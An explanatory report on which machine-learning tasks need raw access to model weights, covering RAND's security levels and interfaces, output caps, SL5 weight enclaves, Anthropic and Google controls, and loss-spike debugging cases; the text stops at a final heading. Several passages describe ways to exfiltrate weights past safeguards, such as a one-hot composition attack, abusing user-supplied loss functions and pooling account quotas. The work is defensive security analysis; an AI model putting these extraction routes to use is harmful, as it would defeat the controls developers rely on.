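# Machine learning engineering tasks that seem to require raw access to model weights

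## What model weights are and why engineers handle them directly

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its abilities depend mostly on a very long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which are then stored in files like any other data. Anyone with the files, some knowledge of the model's design and enough computing power can run the model without the developer knowing and train away its safeguards. A company that keeps its best models private therefore has good reason to guard the files. The American policy research organization RAND (2024) advised such companies to let their own staff access the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard.

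Much engineering work on models starts with someone loading the complete weight files into their own program. This gives them raw access, meaning they can read the model's stored numbers directly and so copy them. RAND held that most uses of the weights do not require raw access, but noted that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) provides it anyway. How much the work itself requires raw access, rather than just the tools used for it, varies from task to task.

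### The parts of a model

The software first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, an attention block mixes information between the vectors. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) gives the example of the word "model", which ends up with different numbers in "fashion model" and "machine learning model". The attention block usually consists of many attention heads, which work in parallel, each with its own weights, and can pick up different relations between words. A second block then processes each vector separately.

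Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication, and the weights are the entries of the matrices. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights in just under 28,000 matrices. Engineers call any array of numbers a tensor, whether it is a list, a matrix or an array with more dimensions. The last matrix produces the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-3). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which the program uses to pick the next token.

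Sanderson and Sun distinguish a model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, from its activations, the intermediate values that the layers compute for each prompt. An engineer who asks to look inside a model may want only the activations, which is a much smaller request than asking for the weights.

Many of the largest models have a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary layer sends every token through the same second block, but a mixture-of-experts layer has many alternatives to that block, called experts. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how a small router scores the experts for each token, the token goes to the few with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. A current example is *Kimi K3* from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. It has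 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, with 96 attention heads, and its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Each token uses only 104 billion parameters. This saves computation but doesn't make the files smaller, since the next token may need different experts.

During training, the program predicts the next token of existing text and measures its error as a single number, the loss. For every weight, it then calculates a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A procedure called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights, and the cycle repeats. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. These averages are called the optimizer state. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and usually the optimizer state, so that training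 can resume after a crash.

### Number formats and file sizes

How much room a model takes up depends on how many bits each weight gets. A 32-bit number is precise; a 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. Developers often train with a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit numbers and use 8-bit or 4-bit versions to run the finished model more cheaply. For a model of one trillion parameters the arithmetic is simple, with eight bits to the byte and 1,000 gigabytes (GB) to the terabyte (TB):

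| Format | Bytes per weight | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| 8-bit | 1 | 1 TB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 500 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger, because low-precision formats need extra scaling factors and developers often leave some parts of a model at higher precision. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters each. Willison (2025) reported in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that the original was 1.03 TB, or about one byte per weight, and that its 4-bit successor was 594 GB. The figures of 2 TB at 16 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits are therefore accurate enough for judging how hard a model is to carry off, and files of either size fit on a portable drive.

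A model takes up more space during training. With everything at 32 bits, *Infra Math for LLM Training* (2025) counts 16 bytes per parameter: four for the weight, four for its gradient and eight for Adam's two averages. That comes to 16 TB for the trillion-parameter model, or 12 TB for a checkpoint that leaves out the gradients. The Chinese company DeepSeek used less space for DeepSeek-V3 by storing both averages at 16 bits, alongside a 32-bit master copy of the weights. *Memory*, a case study of that model's hardware needs, counts the three together as eight bytes of optimizer state per parameter. Because this optimizer state includes the master copy, anyone who receives it also receives the model's weights.

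Activations can take up more memory than the weights, gradients and optimizer state combined. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes a setup for training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips in which each chip would need 199.5 GB without memory-saving techniques, 131.0 GB of it for activations and 68.5 GB for the rest. Across all the chips, the activations total about 33 TB, while a single 16-bit copy of the model's 685 billion weights takes about 1.4 TB, so researchers who never look at the weights can still end up with more data than the model contains.

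### An ordinary working session

Suppose a researcher suspects that the weights in one layer of the trillion-parameter model have grown unusually large. The checkpoint sits on shared storage as a set of files, each holding tensors named for their place in the model. At 16 bits per weight, the weights alone fill 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, so the researcher has to reserve several machines and run the job across them.

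The researcher's script first builds an empty model from the code that describes its architecture. It then opens the files and copies each tensor into its place. The weights are now ordinary variables in a running program. The researcher can print the largest value in the suspect layer, plot the distribution of its values, or halve those values and see how the model's answers to a few prompts change. The researcher takes away a handful of numbers and perhaps a chart.

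All the other tensors are also in memory, though, where any line of code in the script can access them. The framework that loaded them also has a function for saving them, which researchers routinely use to keep modified models. One more call to that function could write the whole model to a personal folder, or to a server outside the company if the network allows the connection. At the operating system level, this is the same event as a legitimate save, since in both cases a program with permission to read the weights writes a large file. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, 2 TB takes about 27 minutes and a 4-bit version takes under seven.

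Someone other than the researcher could have written the extra line. A script like this imports dozens of software packages from outside the company, which run in the same process with the same permissions. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's first author, described the software behind training runs as having "enormous sprawling dependencies". An attacker who tampers with one of those packages gets whatever access the researcher has, and the researcher may never notice.

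### Why this became the default

The common frameworks come from research, where the next experiment is usually unplanned. They expose the weights as plain arrays so that a user can add a measurement or replace a layer and rerun the script a minute later. A service with a fixed set of functions offers only what its designers foresaw, so a user who needs anything else has to ask another team and wait. Nevo said that some of the employees his team interviewed had complained about this prospect.

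Public models reinforced the habit of handling weights directly. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, a 2023 tutorial, has readers write a small language model and load OpenAI's published GPT-2 weights into it. A workshop at a 2025 conference supplied the same model's weights as tables of numbers, "rather than an opaque executable" (AI Engineer, 2025). Industrial software such as NVIDIA's Megatron tools also lets a user load a checkpoint in the format of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, then train it on many chips and export the new weights without converting anything by hand. Anyone can already download a public model's weights, so this convenience creates no risk of theft. Engineers who move to a private model bring the same tools and expectations.

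Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people still had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. He granted that these people, including model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, needed it in some sense to do their jobs. Thiergart (2025) said in the talk *Security* that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expected this to decline. Neither speaker named a company, and practices may well have tightened since.

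Small doubts about individual employees add up quickly when many people have full access to the weights. Nevo asked his listeners to imagine 50 such employees, each of whom the head of a company trusts with 98 percent confidence not to steal the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent figure is an illustration, and real decisions are not fully independent.

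### Four substitutes and three questions

Four arrangements, all based on RAND's proposals, could replace everyday raw access. A mediated tool is a service, such as a public chatbot, that performs fixed operations on the weights for a user and returns limited results, never the weights themselves. An audited job is a program that colleagues review and sign before it runs with access to the weights, with a check or cap on what it sends back. An isolated room is cut off from all networks, and engineers may handle the weights freely inside it but carry no data out. An approved copy is a full copy of the weights made with the recorded consent of several people. Whoever receives it still has all the weights, but the company knows that the copy exists and who agreed to it.

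The choice among these depends first on what the task must read. The researcher with the suspect layer needs only that layer's weights, and a mediated tool that reports the largest value in a chosen layer would answer the question. Other tasks need only activations, logits, or the model's text output, but some must read every tensor.

How much data must leave the protected system is a separate question, though people easily confuse it with the first. A program can read all 2 TB and return a single number. Even large results can often be sent in a smaller form. Nevo's example was a chart, which takes a lot of data to send as a picture. The researcher could instead receive just the data points and draw the chart on their own computer. The amount has to be totaled across repeated requests, since someone could extract the whole model through a tool that returns one weight at a time.

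The remaining question is whether the output is itself a model, as it is when engineers convert a checkpoint, reduce its weights to 4 bits, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Capping the output doesn't help in these cases, because any cap high enough to allow the result also allows a usable model through. File size is an uncertain guide too. Nevo pointed out that a thief might need only 4 bits of every 16 and, for narrow purposes, one expert in eight, which would reduce the 2 TB example to about 63 GB. The one-in-eight figure assumes a model with eight separable experts, whereas Kimi K3 has 896 small ones and may not divide so neatly. Even so, a limit just below the full size of the weights would be far too high.

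## Published designs for restricting access to weights

RAND sorted its advice to AI companies into five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. The third level is meant to withstand criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. At this level, even authorized staff lose raw access to the weights and instead use one of three kinds of interface, which RAND labelled A, B and C. A company's security team may reject any of these as too weak or add others.

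### RAND's three interfaces

Interface A consists of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. The most familiar one runs the finished model on a user's text and returns tokens or logits.

RAND also proposed two functions for fine-tuning. The forward-pass function accepts input vectors, such as token embeddings, and returns the final layer's outputs. On a separate computer, the researcher uses these outputs to compute the loss and a gradient for each output. The backpropagation function accepts those gradients, carries them back through the layers and returns gradients for the input vectors. RAND would give only trusted researchers access to these functions, and they would not be able to see the weights.

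As RAND described them, the two functions let a researcher work out how to improve the inputs to a model, but not how to change the model itself. That is enough for one kind of fine-tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains a few artificial vectors to put in front of each prompt. For ordinary fine-tuning, the service would also have to compute a gradient for every weight, run the optimizer, and store the updated weights internally, as commercial fine-tuning services do.

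Certifying a function requires checking for indirect ways to extract the weights as well as direct copying. RAND gave the example of a function that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the loss. Because a loss function is a program, a dishonest user could write one that returns the value of a weight instead of a measure of error, and with enough calls could obtain the whole model. The forward-pass and backpropagation pair avoids this problem because the loss function runs on the researcher's own computer.

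Interface B lets authorized users run any code next to the weights, but caps the total data that comes back. RAND's example is a server with one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that returns results at a low fixed rate. The researcher with the suspect layer could work much as before, because none of those tasks returns much data. Nobody has to read the script in advance, because the cap would also limit the data a malicious line could send out.

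Interface C is the isolated room, where the company disables USB, Bluetooth and all other external connections, and security staff make sure no electronic storage enters or leaves. RAND considered this promising for the most flexible work, but also more expensive and harder to scale. The design depends on people being unable to carry much information out in their heads or on paper, and RAND thought hidden digital devices might become harder to keep out over time.

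Some tasks, such as setting up a new data center, require an approved copy of the weights. RAND recommended that the approvers include a senior executive, such as the chief information security officer, and that the company keep the copy under the same access controls as the original.

| Arrangement | What the user can run | What can come out | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | Certified functions | The functions' results | The public, indirectly, for text generation; trusted researchers for fine-tuning |
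| Interface B | Any code | A capped amount of data | Up to 100 people |
| Interface C | Any code | Only what people remember or write down | Up to 50 people |
| Approved copy | Whatever the new site allows | The whole model | Up to 20 people |

RAND did not explain how it arrived at the limits of 100, 50 and 20 people, which are well below the hundreds Nevo described as having access. Other rules at the same level would slow work down further. Nobody would have permanent access, and security staff would review each sensitive action in advance, which RAND admitted might cause significant delay.

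Popular debugging and interpretability software, in its usual form, satisfies none of the three interfaces. Running it on a server with capped output would in principle satisfy interface B. But RAND wanted any code that accesses the weights to rely on as little outside code as possible, which is hard to reconcile with an interface for arbitrary code unless RAND meant only the interface's own code. RAND thought popular machine learning platforms would probably fail the strict software review at its fourth level because they have many dependencies. A company would then have to put great effort into securing these platforms or write its own.

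### Checking the output limits

RAND gave several example limits for interface B. Total output per year might stay below 1 percent of the size of the weights. A server might return at most 400 KB an hour. Each approved researcher might receive a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. RAND had models of 1 TB or more in mind, so a 1 TB model is a fair choice for checking whether these limits are consistent with each other.

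| Example figure | Output in a year | Share of a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the weights | 10 GB | 1 percent |
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35 percent |
| One quota of 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2 percent |
| Fifty such quotas | 600 GB | 60 percent |

The hourly limit fits within the annual one, but the quotas are too large for either. A single researcher who used a full quota every month would exceed the annual limit, and fifty would produce sixty times that limit. The fifty researchers' combined output would equal 1 percent of the model's size only if the model were 60 TB. A server that returns 400 KB an hour sends out only about 290 MB a month, less than a third of one researcher's quota.

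RAND argued that the quotas would make theft take too long to be feasible or useful, even if several researchers used their full quotas for it. This is convincing for one thief, since a single account would need almost 42 years to extract the 500 GB of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. But fifty accounts together would need ten months. An outside attacker might take over many accounts at once, so the theft would not require fifty dishonest employees.

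RAND also wrote that researchers "cannot read more than about 100 bits per second". This figure makes more sense as an estimate of how fast people read than as a conversion of the limit of 400 KB an hour, which is about 890 bits a second. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in roughly 25 characters a second, which is 200 bits in an ordinary text file and fewer after compression. The hourly limit would then allow more than a researcher could read on a screen, though that is little help to a researcher who wants to feed the results into another program.

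RAND also warned companies not to base their limits on the size of a model's files because, as Nevo also pointed out, a thief may need only 4 bits per weight and only some of the experts. Attackers will probably find other savings too, so RAND advised companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory, and preferably even less.

For a trillion-parameter model of 2 TB, this means setting the limits as if it were 200 GB at most. One percent is then 2 GB a year, or about 230 KB an hour for all users together. Each of 50 researchers would get a little over 3 MB a month, about 1/300 of the quota in RAND's example. That is plenty for summary statistics and short tables, but in a model as wide as GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 numbers, it would cover the 16-bit activations of only about 135 tokens at a single layer.

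RAND acknowledged that these thresholds are uncertain. It was unclear whether 1 percent of a model's weights would be useful to a thief. If much smaller models became dangerous, capping output might stop working, because the results researchers need would no longer be small compared with the model.

### Stricter versions at the higher levels

RAND's fourth level is designed to defend against attacks by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. At this level, the cap applies to every continuous connection out of the protected system, including those that serve customers. Hardware such as cables with limited bandwidth enforces the cap. RAND suggested limiting the yearly total to 5 percent of the size of the weights, but said the right figure needs more research. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 800 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, far less than a popular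 chatbot produces. A company could spread its customers over many separately protected copies, but it would have to guard each one.

At the fifth level, the training environment and at least part of the research environment move to a completely isolated network. RAND expected some kinds of interpretability research to take place there, with staff working in person and never alone. At most 50 GB a month may leave the network by any means, and several people must review each transfer. That adds up to 600 GB a year, again more than a 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model, so the reviewers would have to provide much of the protection.

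For models that serve customers, RAND proposed new devices based on hardware security modules, which banks and internet companies use to hold secret keys. A module can sign or decrypt a message with its key but has no function for releasing the key. A version for AI would hold the weights in the same way and offer only inference (running the model) and fine-tuning. Its designers would have to restrict the choice of loss function, for the same reason as with interface A. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

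### Weight enclaves

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the fifth level (SL5). The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that started work in 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of the requirements. The requirements are meant to stop attackers who have years to work and budgets of up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on measures that companies have to plan long in advance, such as those involving buildings and chips.

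In this design, a company develops and trains its models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave.

An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, which proves that the company approved that exact version. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding environments inside enclaves, where a researcher could type a command, look at the result and type the next one. The researcher with the suspect layer would have to submit each new idea as an audited job. This is much stricter than RAND's interface B, which accepts any code and relies on the cap. Code that has not passed full review, including experiments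 written by AI models, can still run elsewhere on the isolated network, on confined machines without direct access to the protected weights.

Thiergart and colleagues also want hardware to cap the enclave's outgoing bandwidth, so that the limit holds even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the theft. They have not yet settled on any numbers. Like RAND, they assume that the protected model is much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where it isn't.

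They suggest several ways to stay under the cap. A company can move data-heavy analysis into the enclave and send out only aggregated results. It can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from answers before sending them out. A protected model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which weaker models on the wider network would carry out.

Any transfer above the limit must use encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across several sites, since the sites normally exchange gradients constantly. Thiergart and colleagues list the problem as unsolved. Their one speculative suggestion is a form of training in which the sites synchronize once a day by exchanging drives.

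An attacker may also extract data using only signed code, by combining permitted operations. Suppose a chip accepts one signed program that multiplies a weight matrix by a vector and another that sends a vector to the host computer. Generating text involves both kinds of operation. But if the input vector is all zeros except for a single 1, the product is one column of the matrix. An attacker who controls the host computer could extract the columns one by one and rebuild the model without running unauthorized code, though the bandwidth cap would slow this down.

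Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. One possible defense is for the chip to check that programs run only in an approved order. Another is to merge many small steps into larger programs that never expose intermediate results, and to verify that these programs leak nothing, alone or in combination. The draft leaves open whether such defenses are practical for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

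Thiergart and colleagues list the same four activities as requiring direct access to the weights. Their design runs this work inside the enclave, where programs can access the weights but the people who write those programs see only the output. RAND's fine-tuning functions likewise use all the weights without letting the researcher read any. A task can therefore require a program to have direct access to the weights without requiring any person to have raw access.

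### What Anthropic and Google have announced

By May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had begun to limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these limits, along with other security measures for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. Because the weights are so large, a thief has to either take a long time or cause an unusual amount of traffic, which the company can detect and block.

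Anthropic wants to lower the limits over time until it becomes very difficult to take a model before someone notices, even for an attacker who has already broken into much of the company. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. When it announced the measures, Anthropic also reported that setting the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

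Anthropic also requires two-party authorization for access to the weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission later expires automatically. Unlike RAND's interfaces, which limit what people can do once they have access, this control limits who gets access and when. Anthropic did not say whether an approved employee receives raw access or something narrower.

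Anthropic does not claim that these controls protect against "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. That definition covers every engineer who can use the two-party system, although requiring a second approver presumably makes theft harder for them too. Anthropic also named "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as future work, so some ways around the controls existed in 2025, and such exceptions tend to remain after they are no longer needed.

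In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls, including two-party approval, the limits on outgoing data, hourly renewal of privileged logins, and technical restrictions that stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the protected area. Anthropic claimed only that the limits on outgoing data make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. It gave no rate in that report or the 2025 one, so outsiders cannot compare its limits with RAND's 1 percent.

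Anthropic published a further report in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of it, the company listed ten controls of the same kinds and redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. Sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers remained out of scope, and Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet stop such states. It also expected stealing weights to become relatively more attractive as companies make it harder to copy a model's abilities through its public service.

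Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, planned in 2024 to restrict raw access in stages. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, has a scale of security levels from 0 to 4:

- Level 0 is ordinary industry practice.
- Level 1 limits access to the "raw representations" of the most valuable models and locks down the storage of models and checkpoints.
- Level 2 changes the company's software platforms so that people outside the core research team can no longer access a raw model on their own authority.
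- Level 3 requires developers who still have such access to work on hardened, tamper-resistant workstations that keep detailed logs.
- Level 4 makes the weights generally inaccessible to humans, even when several people act together.

Level 2 exempts the core research team, whose size Google did not state, and allows exceptions for other people "on the basis of business need". Many of the engineers who work with weights most often would presumably belong to the exempt team or qualify for an exception. Level 3 makes their access safer but does not remove it, so general raw access ends only at level 4. Google presented the levels as options and had not yet decided which level to require for particular model capabilities.

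The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) replaces this scale with references to RAND's levels. Google says in a footnote that it follows the goals and principles of those levels rather than RAND's concrete measures, so it has not committed to interfaces A, B and C. The framework does mention "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" as an example of a security measure.

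Google recommends what it calls level 2+ for models that could greatly assist with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction. Level 2+ is RAND's second level plus extra measures such as background checks and teams that look for insider threats. Google recommends level 3, which may include preventing any one person from accessing weights alone, for models that have already sped up AI development substantially. It recommends level 4, which may include isolating the weights, for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a cost similar to the team's.

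Google says it has not gone further sooner because strict security hinders innovation. It adds that the recommendations will be effective only if the whole industry adopts them. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if its protection matches how other companies protect similar models.

### The dispute over headcount and rate limits

The 32 experts RAND interviewed included senior staff of AI companies, government security specialists and researchers of insider threats. They largely agreed on the basic measures but disagreed more as the measures became stricter, especially about those that would greatly hinder productivity and collaboration. RAND highlighted two disputes that bear directly on raw access. It reported the positions in each but did not say which experts, or how many, held them.

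Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo gives the example of 98 percent trust in each employee. At that level of trust, the chance that nobody steals the weights is about 67 percent with 20 people, 36 percent with 50 and 13 percent with 100.

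This calculation assumes that each person with access can take the whole model. RAND thought that better interfaces could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, and its limits accordingly allow five times as many people to run code with capped output as to make copies. A hundred people who can each extract 1 GB a month may well pose less risk than twenty who can each take the whole model, so the number of people with access is a poor measure of a company's security unless we also know what each of them can do.

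Experts disagreed more sharply about rate limits. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft that would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Anthropic has had limits in place since 2025 and has continued to release new models, which is some evidence against the second view. But a loose limit would interfere little with work and prevent little theft, so it is hard to tell how much this example proves without knowing the actual rate.

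Both groups may be right about different tasks. A quota of 1 GB a month would not hinder an engineer who wants the largest value in a layer, but at that rate, exporting all the activations from the DeepSeek-V3 training setup, about 33 TB, would take about 2,750 years. Running the analysis where the weights are stored solves this problem if a small summary is enough, but the engineer has to know in advance what to summarize.

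## Finding the cause of a loss spike in a large training run

In a healthy training run, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A loss spike is a sudden jump that interrupts this decline. Engineers who investigate one often don't know in advance which numbers they need to see, so loss spikes are a hard test for any system that prevents raw access to the weights.

Many spikes pass within a few steps. Others leave the model permanently worse, or the loss keeps rising until someone stops the run. *COPUS* (2026), a study of batch sizes in training, describes how two teams responded to spikes. Google's engineers saw about 20 while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They returned to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The developers of OPT, a Meta model, lowered the learning rate, which sets the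 size of each update, and restarted. For *K2-V2* (2025), the Institute of Foundation Models rolled back only when a spike was wide.

A program inside the protected system can monitor the loss, load an older checkpoint and skip a batch without anyone seeing the weights. Engineers need a diagnosis when the spikes keep coming back or the loss doesn't recover.

Spikes are still common. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the successors to K2-V2, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. (Neither family is related to Moonshot's Kimi K2.) The team scored each step by how abnormal its loss was compared with recent steps, and counted any score above 5 as a spike. In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. In the most similar new model, only 52 percent did, so almost half came after much of the compute had been used. The team also found that the gradient norm,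 which measures the overall size of the gradient, was a poor early warning of spikes.

### The usual suspects

Engineers usually suspect attention logits that have grown too large, an optimizer state that no longer fits the gradients, bad data, rounding errors or a faulty chip.

Adam can cause a loss spike because it divides its running average of the gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. With a common setting, the average of the squares keeps 99.9 percent of its old value at each step, so it reacts slowly. If the gradients shrink for a while and then grow, Adam divides by a number that is too small and takes too large a step. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) documents this in a model with about 10 million parameters. Before each of seven spikes, the average of the squares for some groups of weights shrank by 0.1 percent a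 step, as it does when new gradients add almost nothing to it, and then rose sharply. Spikes became rarer when the researchers kept less of the old average at each step, and the same change helped in a model with 187 million parameters. They needed only the overall size of the averages in each group of weights to see the pattern.

A step that is too large can raise the loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with a model of two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which forms the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley, which measures how steeply its sides rise, is w₁² + w₂². If the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, each step jumps across the floor and lands higher on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.95, the limit is 2.11. When training starts at a point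 above this limit, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01. Whether the spikes in large training runs work this way is an open question.

Bad data may be only part of the cause of a loss spike, even though skipping a batch often seems to help. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small models, skipping the batches that triggered fast spikes and restoring the optimizer state only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest loss made the visible spikes disappear, but the models learned less well. The paper concluded that the weights or the optimizer state must also contribute to the spikes.

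They also studied a slower failure, which they call a time-bomb spike, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates for good. They traced it to rounding in the last matrix, which produces the next-token logits. Adam tends to push all these logits in the same direction. This would be harmless with exact arithmetic, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But developers mostly train in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with a huge range and only about three significant digits. Around 300, neighboring BF16 numbers are 2 apart, so a logit of 301 is rounded to 300 or 302. As the logits grow, rounding erases the differences between them.

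Chen and colleagues measured this by computing the same logits at 16 and 32 bits and taking the typical difference, a single number that grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Runs stayed stable if they computed the last layer at 32 bits or used a simpler optimizer for it. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers raised the learning rates to provoke spikes, so the result may not explain every late spike in a much larger model.

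### Kimi K2 and its attention logits

Attention logits, unlike next-token logits, are scores computed inside an attention head. The head multiplies each token's vector by one weight matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. An attention logit is the dot product of one token's query and another token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Softmax turns these logits into the proportions in which the head mixes information from other tokens.

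Moonshot wanted to train Kimi K2 with Muon, an optimizer that had helped models learn more from the same amount of data than AdamW (a common variant of Adam). *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trial run with 53 billion parameters in which the largest attention logits soon passed 1,000. Logits of that size usually lead to instability, including large loss spikes. Moonshot found two existing remedies inadequate. Capping the logits can still let the dot products grow too large before the cap applies. Normalizing the queries and keys doesn't work with Kimi K2's form of attention, because the finished model never builds its full keys when it runs.

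Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights instead:

1. During each training step, the program records the largest attention logit of every head in the current batch, S.
2. The optimizer updates the weights as usual.
3. For every head where S exceeds a threshold τ, the program computes γ = τ/S and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each.

An attention logit is a product of a query and a key, so multiplying both by √γ multiplies the logit by γ. Moonshot set τ to 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, γ is 0.25, so the program halves the query and key weights, and the same text would then produce a logit of about 100. In Kimi K2, the heads share the part of the key that encodes token positions. Changing this part for one head would affect the others, so the program leaves it alone and multiplies the matching part of that head's query by γ instead of √γ.

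Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 percent of the heads exceeded the threshold of 100. After that, every head stayed below it, so the rule had no further effect. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and a stricter threshold of 30, the rule hardly changed the loss. Moonshot did not report a full-size run without the rule, so it is unclear how many spikes it prevented.

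The diagnosis and the remedy both relied on one number per head. The program had to change the weights, but no engineer had to look at them. Moonshot looked at whole matrices only to explain why Muon causes the problem more often than Adam. It compared their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and found that they were more evenly spread in weights trained with Muon. This fits Moonshot's hypothesis that Muon's updates are more likely to reinforce directions that are already strong. This analysis can also return one number per matrix.

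### The FlashAttention collapse

Standard attention stores a score for every pair of tokens. FlashAttention, which most developers now use, saves a lot of memory by computing the same result in small blocks, without storing the full table of scores. For over two years, users reported that GPT-2 models trained with FlashAttention in BF16 suddenly collapsed after several thousand steps. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) identifies the cause.

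They used a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. They recorded the order of the training data in a run that failed and used it again in every later run, so differences in the data could not affect the comparison. Then they narrowed down the cause:

1. They turned off the block-by-block computation. Training still failed, so the blocks were not the problem.
2. They computed the spectral norm of the weights in each layer, which is the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The attention block in the second layer stood out. When they used standard attention in that layer only, training became stable.
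3. FlashAttention's backward pass uses a shortcut, one number per token that it computes from the attention output and the output's gradient. Training was stable with an equivalent formula that avoids the rounded output. It was also stable when they computed the output itself at 32 bits, so the rounding of that output was to blame.
4. They computed the spectral norm of each head's query weights. Six heads stood out, and more precise outputs for these six were enough to prevent the collapse. They went on with head 8, which had the largest norm.

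Up to this point, they could work with the loss curve and a few numbers per layer or head. To find out why rounding caused a collapse, they had to examine the values in the tensors.

The error in the gradient of the query weights is a sum over all tokens. Each token contributes the rounding error in its shortcut number, multiplied by a matrix that depends on the token. Qiu and Yao plotted the matrices for different tokens and training steps and found that they were similar. They also added up the rounding errors from step 6,580 to step 6,680 and found that the sum was consistently positive. The errors therefore kept pushing the weights in the same direction, whereas random errors would have largely cancelled out.

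Next they examined the token at position 718 and found that two entries of its output were slightly too negative. The error in one of them grew in jumps, at positions where an attention weight, before scaling, was exactly 1. This happens when the token at that position has the highest score in the row. The program then adds that token's value to the sum unchanged, and for this entry most of the values were negative. Adding two such values can produce a result with one binary digit too many for BF16. In their example, the exact sum is about −4.704, but BF16 stores −4.71875. Rounding mostly made the result more negative, so the errors accumulated.

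To fix this, Qiu and Yao had the program subtract a different constant from the scores whenever several tie for the maximum, so that no attention weight is exactly 1. The change would not affect the result in exact arithmetic, and with it their small GPT-2 model trained stably for 600,000 steps. They tested only GPT-2 models and warned that other models and number formats may fail for other reasons.

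A histogram would have been enough to show that most of the values were negative. But without the earlier results, nobody would have asked for a histogram of one entry in head 8 of the second layer.

### Chips that compute wrongly without an alarm

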